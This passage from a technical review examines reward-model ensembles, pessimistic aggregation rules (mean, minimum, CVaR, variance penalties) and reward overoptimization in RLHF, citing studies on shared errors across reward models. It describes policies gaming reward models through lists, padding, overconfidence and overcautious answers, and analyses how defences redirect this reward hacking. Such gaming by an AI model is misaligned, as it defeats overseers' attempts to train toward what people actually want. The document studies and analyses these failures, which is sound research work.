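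Taking the minimum across reward models did about as well as the variance penalty where figures for both are available. The minimum won 58.3% of comparisons in best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models and 57.9% in PPO with the 7-million-parameter ones. Among these rules, whether the rule was averaging or pessimistic mattered more than which form of pessimism it used.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five members disagreed about the policy's responses during PPO. With correct labels, the variance of their scores nearly tripled when the policy trained on the mean, but rose only slightly when it trained with the variance penalty. With flipped labels, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with a mild penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was moving toward responses that the members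 scored differently, and the penalty kept it away from most of them.

An alternative to combining several reward models would be to find one that can't be exploited, but standard tests are a poor way to identify it. Among the five 44-million-parameter models trained on correct labels, the one that fitted held-out comparisons worst showed no overoptimization, while some that fitted them better did.

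### Ensembles with different pretraining

The ensemble members in that experiment all started from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles work better when their members also differ in pretraining. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model into five reward models per task, for a total of 25 per task and size.

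The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and writing news summaries that agree with their source. For the first two, which used human preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. This keeps scores comparable across models.

The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when selecting from 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining picked the same one 40% of the time, and two with the same pretraining did so 57% of the time.

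Reward models with the same pretraining also shared more errors than those with different pretraining. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points above. Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed only about half as much inflation as changing the pretraining seed.

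Eisenstein and colleagues compared aggregation rules using ensembles of five reward models, with a larger reward model as the evaluator. The table gives the share of prompts on which the best-of-n response beat an ordinary response from the same policy, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for conversations. The ensembles in the table differ in pretraining.

| Task | Size | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
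|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Conversations | 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Conversations | 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Conversations | 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

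Averaging the scores of several reward models raised the win rate by 2.5 to 5.8 points over a single reward model. Using the minimum score instead of the mean changed the win rate by between −2.4 and +0.6 points, and it helped only for summaries with the smallest reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that variation between the models in an ensemble may be a bigger problem in that case.

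The choice of reward models in the ensemble mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. With the largest reward models, the mean of an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3% of the summary comparisons, compared with 90.0% for the ensemble whose members differed in pretraining. However, pretraining several models takes much more compute than fine-tuning several copies of an existing one.

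Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy with reinforcement learning for each KL penalty. On the conversation task with the smallest reward models, lowering the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 caused overoptimization with every type of ensemble, as measured by the evaluator's average scores.

| Reward | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
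| Same pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Subtracting the standard deviation raised the score slightly when the ensemble members shared their pretraining, but lowered it when they didn't. Averaging diverse models gave the best result under the weaker KL penalty. These figures have no error ranges, so the differences between rules may partly be chance. Still, they show that penalizing disagreement doesn't reliably prevent overoptimization. With the larger reward models, the same change in the KL penalty raised the evaluator's score for all the ensembles.

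The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared responses using PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. It too rated responses optimized against ensembles higher than those optimized against single reward models. But in reinforcement learning, its judgments showed more reward hacking than the first evaluator's scores had, and some hacks remained even with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

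### An audit with checkable answers

Learned evaluators are unnecessary when a program can check the answers. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab compared aggregation rules on 320 school math problems. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models scored them. Afrin and Shihab tuned the rules on some of the problems and tested them on 120 others, counting a selected solution as good if its final answer was correct.

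The experiment covered all 31 combinations of the five reward models. Comparing all combinations of each size separates the effect of having more models from the effect of having better ones. On average, using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also lowered score inflation, the amount by which the selected solution's score exceeds its quality (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), by 0.107, with an interval from 0.080 to 0.139. The reduction in inflation is much better established than the gain in correct selections, whose interval nearly reaches zero.

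No rule selected significantly more correct solutions than the mean. The mean selected a correct solution for 12 of the 120 problems. The minimum, the variance penalty and a weighting based on how the models' errors vary together each selected 13. The single model that had done best on the tuning problems selected 9, and a perfect rule would have selected 44.

This audit could easily have missed a useful difference. The language model solved the problems only 3% of the time, and 59% of the problems had no correct solution among the 32 candidates, so no rule could succeed on them. The interval for the advantage of the minimum over the mean runs from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points, so the data do not rule out a gain of 4 points, which would be large compared with the mean's success rate of 10%. The results show that any advantage was too small to detect in this setting, and that lower score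 inflation does not necessarily lead to much better choices. Of the rules that Afrin and Shihab compared with the mean, all except the error-based weighting inflated scores more than the mean did.

### Using disagreement to slow the policy down

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested the variance-aware approach from the previous section, in which the policy moves less readily toward disputed responses. They used ten reward models of 2 billion parameters. In both versions of their experiment, the reward was the ensemble's mean score R. The ordinary version maximized the average of

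R − log(π / π_ref)

and the variance-aware version maximized the average of

R − σ² log(π / π_ref)

where σ² is the variance of the ten scores for the response.

Banerjee and colleagues tested consistency between runs. They trained 80 policies with each version, starting from the small language model GPT-2, and scored them with a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward. The variance-aware policies varied less in their average score. This matters to a developer who trains only one policy and so can't choose among several runs.

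In an illustrative simulation with three possible responses, the worst response had the most uncertain score, so it sometimes received the highest score. Across 1,000 simulated sets of scores, the ordinary policy ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware policy.

Part of the effect may again come from the policy staying closer to its starting point, because the variance-aware version has a stronger KL penalty wherever σ² is greater than 1. In further experiments, Banerjee and colleagues had language models give a range of plausible scores for each response and defined the true reward as the middle of that range, so these experiments can't reveal errors that lie outside it.

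### Why the results differ

The studies applied very different amounts of optimization pressure. Best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of 2.5 nats with 32 candidates, 3.2 with 64 and 8.4 with 12,500. Only the best-of-n test by Coste and colleagues applied enough pressure to show overoptimization of the mean, and only after they had flipped a quarter of the labels. The best-of-n comparisons by Eisenstein and colleagues and by Afrin and Shihab mostly measure which rule selects better responses under moderate pressure, where there may have been little overoptimization to prevent.

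The kind of label error also differed. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, regardless of what the responses said. Reward models that start from different random weights probably fit such errors in different ways, which would explain why their disagreement was so high from the beginning. A penalty on disagreement can then steer the policy away from responses where random errors had a large effect. Human raters make random mistakes too, but they also share biases, such as a preference for confident-sounding answers. Random flips reproduce how often raters disagree with one another, but not these biases. Every ensemble member can learn such a bias from the same data, and neither averaging nor taking the minimum removes it.

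Ensemble diversity can both help and hurt pessimism. When members' errors vary more, at least one member is more likely to give an exploit a low score, which makes the minimum safer. But averaging also works better when errors vary, so it leaves less for the minimum to correct. Some member is also more likely to score a good response too low, which lowers the minimum for that response. In the conversation experiment with the smallest reward models, subtracting the standard deviation helped only the ensemble with less diverse members, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

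Even ensemble members with different pretraining can make errors that are far from independent. In a separate audit, Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging four reward models from three model families reduced error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would.

Pessimism probably helped most in PPO because PPO changes the policy, whereas best-of-n only chooses among responses the original policy already produces. PPO can therefore make a response common that the original policy would almost never have given. Few such responses appear in the reward models' training data, so the members of an ensemble extrapolate differently, and a penalty on their disagreement is larger. Eisenstein and colleagues found that agreement between reward models on how to rank a policy's responses fell during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward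 models had different pretraining.

But pessimism had no clear advantage under PPO in Eisenstein and colleagues' own experiments. With the largest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean of an ensemble with different pretraining changed the evaluator's score from 2.37 to 2.40 for Reddit summaries and from 2.65 to 2.69 for conversations. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues tracked scores over a fixed number of steps, so the two studies also differ in how far they optimized a given reward.

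### Does disagreement track error?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), which predates the overoptimization experiments, Gleave and Irving measured how well disagreement between reward models predicts their error. They trained one reward model on many human comparisons of summaries and treated its predicted preference probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they knew each ensemble's exact error on every comparison.

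The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error. If disagreement and error were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.36, about a quarter of the largest 10% of errors would have below-average disagreement. An objective that penalizes disagreement would penalize those errors less than average.

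Disagreement among ensemble members was also too weak a signal to help Gleave and Irving choose which comparisons to have labelled. A reward model trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen by disagreement was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. The later results on pretraining seeds support this explanation.

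*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four newer ways for a reward model to estimate its own uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that share one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight lightweight adapters, each of which modifies the language model slightly
- repeated scoring with different parts of the network switched off at random
- a statistical formula that measures how unfamiliar a response's features are

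On RewardBench, calibration errors were mostly below 0.10, so when a reward model predicted an 80% probability that raters would prefer a response, the real figure was typically within about 10 percentage points. Each method also gave lower and upper limits for that probability, which in most cases were off by less than 0.04 on average. No method was best throughout. Starting from a language model already tuned for reward modelling improved results more consistently than any choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

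These figures are only limited evidence that the estimates would hold up under optimization. A limit's error counts only cases where the true probability falls outside it, so a method can achieve a low error by giving very wide limits. Calibration errors are also averages over large groups of predictions. If a reward model were confidently wrong about one response in 1,000, the average would hardly change, but a search through 12,500 responses would include about 12 such errors. *RewardUQ* does not include policy training, so it can't show how reliable the estimates remain once training pushes a policy toward such responses.

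Disagreement may be more useful during optimization than these tests on fixed responses suggest, because the policy moves toward unfamiliar responses, where both errors and disagreement can grow. Consistent with this, variance across the reward models nearly tripled in the experiment by Coste and colleagues when the policy optimized their mean reward. But these figures are averages over many responses, so they show only that disagreement rose during training, not that it was highest for the responses with the largest errors. A test of that would compare the reward models' disagreement with the gold model's score on each response at several points in training.

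## Does pessimism push the policy toward errors that all the reward models share?

Pessimism across reward models lowers the reward for responses that the models dispute. If all the models overrate a response, its reward stays high, and it can become the best-scoring option once the disputed responses have dropped. Suppose five reward models score three responses:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Average of lowest two | True reward |
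|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 5, 7, 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| B | 12, 11, 9, 2, 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 7, 7, 8, 7, 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 1 |

The mean selects B, on which the models disagree. The tail rule, which averages the lowest two scores (CVaR at 0.4), selects C, which every model overrates by at least 5 points. Without C, the tail rule would select A and raise the true reward from 1 to 6. With C, it only replaces one bad response with another, and if C's true reward were −2, it would do worse than the mean.

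Changing the formula doesn't help, because the mean, the minimum, CVaR and the variance-penalized mean all rank C above A. Sorted from lowest to highest, C's scores are 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, each one point above the matching score for A. The spread is therefore the same for both responses, and every formula gives C one point more than A.

How often a tail rule selects a response like C depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose 93% of a policy's responses are like A, 5% are like B and 2% are like C. Best-of-n then gives these results:

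| n | Rule | B selected | C selected | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Mean | 34% | 10% | 3.8 |
| 8 | Lowest two | 0% | 15% | 5.3 |
| 32 | Mean | 81% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 32 | Lowest two | 0% | 48% | 3.6 |
| 256 | Mean | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 256 | Lowest two | 0% | 99% | 1.0 |

With 32 candidates, the tail rule more than doubles the true reward, but it also selects C almost five times as often, so it both curbs hacking and redirects it. With 256 candidates, at least one C is nearly always available and the gain disappears. If C's true reward were −2, the tail rule would still be better with 32 candidates (2.2 against 1.2) but much worse with 256 (−2.0 against 1.0).

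The frequencies here are invented. Real ones depend on how much error reward models share and how easily a policy can find it.

### Why scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab divide each reward model's score for a response into three parts:

score of model j = q + c + u_j

Here q is the true reward, c is the shared error and u_j is the model-specific error. Their full version also gives each model an offset for each prompt, which can't change which response has the highest mean score. If the errors are independent of one another and there are k models, then

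variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/k) · Var(u)

where disagreement is the variance of the k scores. Adding models reduces only the model-specific part of the error, and disagreement depends only on that part. Suppose one ensemble of five has Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, while another has Var(c) = 0.1 and Var(u) = 4. The second ensemble disagrees 40 times as much, yet its mean score is slightly more accurate, with an error variance of 0.9 against 1.02.

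More sophisticated calculations on the scores have the same limit. C's scores could come from a true reward of 7 and errors of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, or from a true reward of 1 and errors of 6, 6, 7, 6 and 5. Adding any amount to a response's true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so an aggregation rule alone can't separate true reward from shared error. Afrin and Shihab conclude that separating them takes either outside evidence, such as an answer key, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

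Shared error also enters their limit for best-of-K selection with thin-tailed errors. Apart from the prompt offset, the winner's mean score overstates its true reward by an expected amount of at most

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the mean score's error if the errors are normal, and a similar measure of spread otherwise. With Var(c) = 1, Var(u) = 4 and K = 32, the limit is 5.9 for one reward model and 3.7 for four. No number of models can bring it below 2.6, because the shared error remains.

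On average, the winner's true reward falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount. This bound is loose, since the actual shortfall never exceeded 12% of it in simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, error correlation and K.

The bounds also hold for a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and have thin tails given everything tried so far. Policy training can violate this condition because it moves the policy toward responses that the models overrate.

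### What it takes to measure the shared error

An outside judge can help measure shared error, but its own mistakes distort the measurement. If the judge overrates a response by 2 points, every ensemble member seems to underrate it by 2, which looks like a shared error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the error in the mean score had a true variance of 0.625. Measuring it against one judge whose error had a variance of 1 gave 1.63. With two judges whose errors were independent, the covariance between the errors measured against each judge gave 0.62, because it leaves out each judge's noise.

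Real judges may not be independent, or even measure the same thing. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, both outside the ensemble. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Open-ended prompts have no answer key to show which judge is closer to the truth.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify real ensembles on school math problems, using the answer key as one judge and a reward model as the other. The certificate estimates the error variance from pairs of solutions, adds an allowance for sampling error, and derives a limit on the winner's overstatement. With 80 pairs and scores from 0 to 1, the median estimate was 0.017, but the allowance was about 0.61. As a result, none of the 855 certificates gave a tighter limit than the range of the scores already did. The allowance shrinks with the square root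 of the number of pairs, so reducing it to about 0.017 would require around 100,000 pairs.

### Averaging already shifts the errors

Ensembles can redirect hacking even without pessimism. Suppose the true reward and the shared error each have variance 1, each model's specific error has variance 4, and all are independent and normal. Best-of-K selects the response with the highest mean score across the ensemble. Let m be the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is about 2.1 for K = 32 and 3.2 for K = 1,000.

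With one reward model, the scores have a variance of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the winning score averages √6 · m. Each part contributes to that score in proportion to its variance, so the true reward contributes a sixth, or 0.41m. Averaging four models reduces the variance of the specific error from 4 to 1.

| Reward models | True reward | Shared error | Specific error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
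| 1 | 0.41m | 0.41m | 1.63m | 2.04m |
| 4 | 0.58m | 0.58m | 0.58m | 1.15m |
| Very many | 0.71m | 0.71m | 0 | 0.71m |

Averaging four reward models instead of using one raises the winner's true reward by 41% and cuts its total error by 43%, so it curbs hacking at equal optimization pressure. It also raises the winner's shared error by 41%. Shared error therefore grows from a fifth of the winner's total error to half.

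A pessimistic rule can't separate true reward from shared error in this model. Both enter every member's score in the same way, so the mean, the minimum and CVaR depend on the two only through their sum. Since the two have the same variance here, the winner has on average as much shared error as true reward under any of these rules. A rule that is better at filtering out specific error selects a winner with more of both. If the shared error had three times the variance of the true reward, the winner would have on average three times as much shared error as true reward.

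The true reward still rises with K under all these rules, as it does with any independent normal noise. Shared errors are more dangerous if they grow as quality falls, for example when padding makes an answer worse but raises its score from every reward model. Rare but enormous errors can cause a different kind of failure.

### Rare, enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when reward errors have heavy tails, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, without being any better than the reference. Heavy tails mean that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

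Suppose an error exceeds t points with probability 1/t². A policy could raise the probability of errors above 1,000 points from one in a million to one in 100. This would add at least 10 points to its average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of errors above 100,000 points from one in 10 billion to one in 10,000 would also add at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats. A KL penalty hardly affects such a policy because it behaves normally almost all the time.

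Taking the minimum score across reward models is a strong defence against large overestimates if the models' errors are independent. If each of five models scores 1% of responses more than 10 points too high, the chance that the minimum is more than 10 points too high is (1/100)⁵, or one in 10 billion. The mean protects much less, because a single error above 50 points is enough to raise it by 10, and this happens for about 0.2% of responses. If all five models share the same error, both the mean and the minimum are more than 10 points too high for 1% of responses.

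Suppose each score contains a shared error and a model-specific error, both with this distribution. The approximate frequencies of errors above 10 points are as follows.

| Reward | Errors above 10 | Proportion due to shared error |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2% | half |
| Mean of five | 1.2% | five sixths |
| Minimum of five | 1% | nearly all |

Taking the minimum across the reward models removes large errors specific to individual models without making large shared errors more common. But a search through 1,000 responses would still find about ten large shared errors, which the policy could still exploit.

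The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have lighter tails. When the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point.

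Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the true reward is unbounded and the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They think real errors probably aren't independent of the true reward. Light tails therefore make one extreme kind of failure less likely but don't rule out ordinary overoptimization of features such as length.

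### Exploits that survived averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such features by comparing the preference data with the outputs of policies trained on either the mean of five differently pretrained reward models or one of the five alone.

In the conversation task, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's answers contained lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained them, so the labels did not favor lists overall. The reward models must have learned to favor lists indirectly, perhaps from features that tend to go with them.

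The summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied twice as much text from the posts. Preferred summaries in the preference data were also a little longer and copied a little more, but optimization amplified these tendencies far beyond anything in the data.

In the news task, where the reward measured only agreement with the source, policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the risk of error. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model gave high scores to the same simple strategy.

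They explain these failures by how ensembles behave far from their training data. Ensemble members tend to disagree about responses that are hard to classify as good or bad, where small differences between the models change the classification. Optimization moves the policy away from these responses and toward ones that all the models rate as clearly good, where the models can extrapolate the same mistake with little disagreement.

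These results show that shared errors persist under averaging, but they leave open whether pessimism makes the policy exploit those errors more, because Eisenstein and colleagues reported these measurements only for the mean. A lower-tail rule might have reduced the use of lists. Only three of the five policies trained on single reward models reached about 50% lists, so the other two reward models may have rewarded lists less, and the minimum would have given those two more influence than the mean did.

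### How much error do current models share?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that models from different developers share a large part of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

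Kohli summarized the overlap between the models' errors as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.39, this gives 2.18. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated models would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. On RewardBench, the nine provided about 2.0.

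A minimum rule fails only if every member is wrong, so the average correlation understates the problem. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Some of these pairs may be ambiguous, because Kohli deliberately included many on which the human annotators disagreed.

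Choosing models from different families may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the proportion of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

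Gorbett and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activations, and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% of them when their errors are independent, 9.8% when the correlation is 0.36 and 8.2% when it is 0.26. The measured rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

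A developer who treats agreement as evidence of quality also needs to know how often agreed verdicts are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that, of the claims two models both accepted in their written answers, as many as 37% were false. One model's repeated answers to the same question can also agree and be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

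Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on two models' activations to find false claims among those the models had accepted. Given one false and one true claim, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 65% of the time on new ones. This is consistent with the limit Afrin and Shihab proved, because activations contain information that the scores leave out.

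These studies all used general language models on fixed questions. None searched for responses that would fool the models, so they can't show how much error reward models share after a policy has optimized against them. Optimization could make the shared part of the error larger by selecting for it, as in the calculation with normal errors, or smaller by moving the policy to responses on which the models extrapolate differently.

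### Which biases would a lower tail miss?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five trained reward models, including the one then leading a standard benchmark. They tested length bias by pairing a wrong answer to a math problem with either a short or a padded correct answer. The oldest reward model favored padding, while several newer ones penalized it, probably because their developers had tried to remove the older bias. The two kinds would score padded answers differently, so a lower-tail rule applied to an ensemble containing both would penalize those answers.

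All five reward models shared a different bias, this one against expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to a wrong answer, every model tended to prefer the version without it. The models were also 22.6% less accurate, on average, at picking correct answers when those answers expressed uncertainty. Three of the five came from the same training pipeline, which may account for some of the overlap, but the other two had the same bias. Because all five scores are biased in the same direction, taking their minimum wouldn't correct the bias.

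These results suggest how pessimism could redirect hacking. A policy trained against the lower tail of these five models could gain little from padding, but it could still gain by sounding more certain than it should.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a shift of this kind with a different defence, a length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the reward models from the bias study, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version with four random seeds.

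The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed near their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. But short answers may also leave less room for caveats and reasoning, so brevity itself could explain some of the change.

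They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The new bias appears only in the responses the policy produces after optimizing against the corrected reward. So a better score for an ensemble on a benchmark such as RewardBench can't rule out redirection. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule it out.

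### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed only the tail level of an ensemble and measured which errors the policy then exploited. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues each compared aggregation rules, but they measured overall quality and did not sort the bad responses by how much the reward models disagreed about them. The length-penalty experiment measured a shift between exploits, but it used a single reward model and did not optimize a lower tail.

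Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative training led to more reward hacking, but they studied a different kind of conservatism. They varied how close each policy stayed to its reference in an early training stage, then trained every policy on the plain mean of three reward models. The evidence is also weak because they compared only three settings, and three results fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. Their measure of hacking also divides each reward by its starting value, which probably explains why one reported gap reached about −3 million.

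The simplest way to run the missing test would be with best-of-n. For each prompt, researchers could draw one set of candidates, score them with five reward models, and select a response at each of several tail levels, from the mean down to the minimum. An answer key or independent human raters would identify the bad selections. If pessimism redirects reward hacking, the number of bad selections on which the reward models disagree little would rise as the tail level fell.

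Policy training would be a stronger test, because a policy can learn to produce shared exploits that are rare among its original responses. Afrin and Shihab plan to compare the mean and the minimum in a larger policy-training study, but they have not yet run it.

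## What makes the lower tail sensitive to confident errors, and what does it cost?

The tail rule selected response C because all five reward models scored it too high. Since the scores alone can't separate shared error from true reward, a remedy requires other information. Developers can measure how far a response lies from familiar data, search for overrated responses and retrain the reward model on them, or widen the set of reward functions they treat as possible. Similarly, the plausible-set agent in the driving experiment was safe because its ranges allowed for a crash even where the record contained none. But each remedy also lowers the reward of some good responses.

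### Distance from familiar data

A reward model computes a score in two stages. Its language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding e, and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from how well the training data pin down those weights. They add up the embeddings of all the training responses in a matrix

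M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

and give a new response the uncertainty

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where λ is a small constant, I is the identity matrix and b is larger if the developer wants more confidence. Suppose two uncorrelated features of the embedding have sums of squares of 10,000 and 100 over the training data. Ignoring λ, one unit of the well-covered feature has an uncertainty of 0.01b, and one unit of the other has 0.1b. This calculation needs only one reward model, and U can be large even for a response that every member of an ensemble would overrate.

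Their training method, AdvPO, lets an adversary choose any final-layer weights that are close enough to the trained weights φ, with closeness measured by M. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of a set of acceptable reference answers. The policy's worst-case lead over those answers is then

φ · g − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

and training maximizes this lead minus a KL penalty. Because g is an average, the penalty applies to the whole policy and not to single responses. If half of the policy's answers are unusually long and half unusually short, the average length doesn't change and neither does the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response for its own uncertainty. The price is that unusual bad answers can cancel out in the average too.

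In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, U rose as the gap between the learned score and the gold score widened. On the summarization task, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with the gap. Ordinary PPO overoptimized, while AdvPO kept the gold score high. But AdvPO also stayed closer to its starting point, so the two methods weren't compared at equal optimization pressure.

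Zhang and colleagues then trained on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the policies' answers. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each response | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
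| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference answers, so much of the gain came from having good answers to refer to, not from pessimism alone.

The matrix M depends on which responses the reward model was trained on and doesn't reflect whether their labels were right. If raters marked down expressions of uncertainty throughout the training data, U stays small because the data cover that feature well, even though the learned weight is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also list their reliance on the last layer as a limitation. If a true claim and a false one have the same embedding, no choice of final-layer weights can score them differently.

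Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the space in which they measure distance. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a latent vector S before scoring it. In principle, training maximizes

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, Y is the rater's choice and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term favors keeping whatever helps to predict the choice, and the second penalizes keeping anything else about the text.

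During policy training, they subtract a penalty for unusual latent vectors. They take responses from the policy before reinforcement learning, calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their latent vectors, and use the reward

r − γ √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where s is the new response's latent vector and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root, called the Mahalanobis distance, measures each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 in both gives a distance of 5.02, almost all of it from the second coordinate.

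Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 mark responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off-topic, or wordy and repetitive. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, these responses lay far from the mean in the compressed space. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space were not reliably hacked responses, so the compression seems to matter.

With Llama 2, policies trained on InfoRM with the distance penalty beat policies trained on ensembles. On helpfulness prompts, they won 50.9% of comparisons and lost 13.6% against the ensemble mean, and won 45.5% and lost 16.7% against the ensemble minimum. Most of this advantage came from InfoRM, which beat the minimum by 44.0% to 17.7% without the penalty. The penalty clearly helped only on harmlessness prompts, where some hacking had remained. There, InfoRM with the penalty beat InfoRM without it by 39.2% to 16.3%, compared with 28.2%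 to 24.2% on helpfulness prompts.

GPT-4 both marked the hacked responses and judged the comparisons, so an exploit that appeals to GPT-4 would count as an improvement. The compression can also miss some hacks. If raters never checked citations, the difference between real and invented sources doesn't help predict their choices, so training favors discarding it. An answer with invented sources can then be close to the mean.

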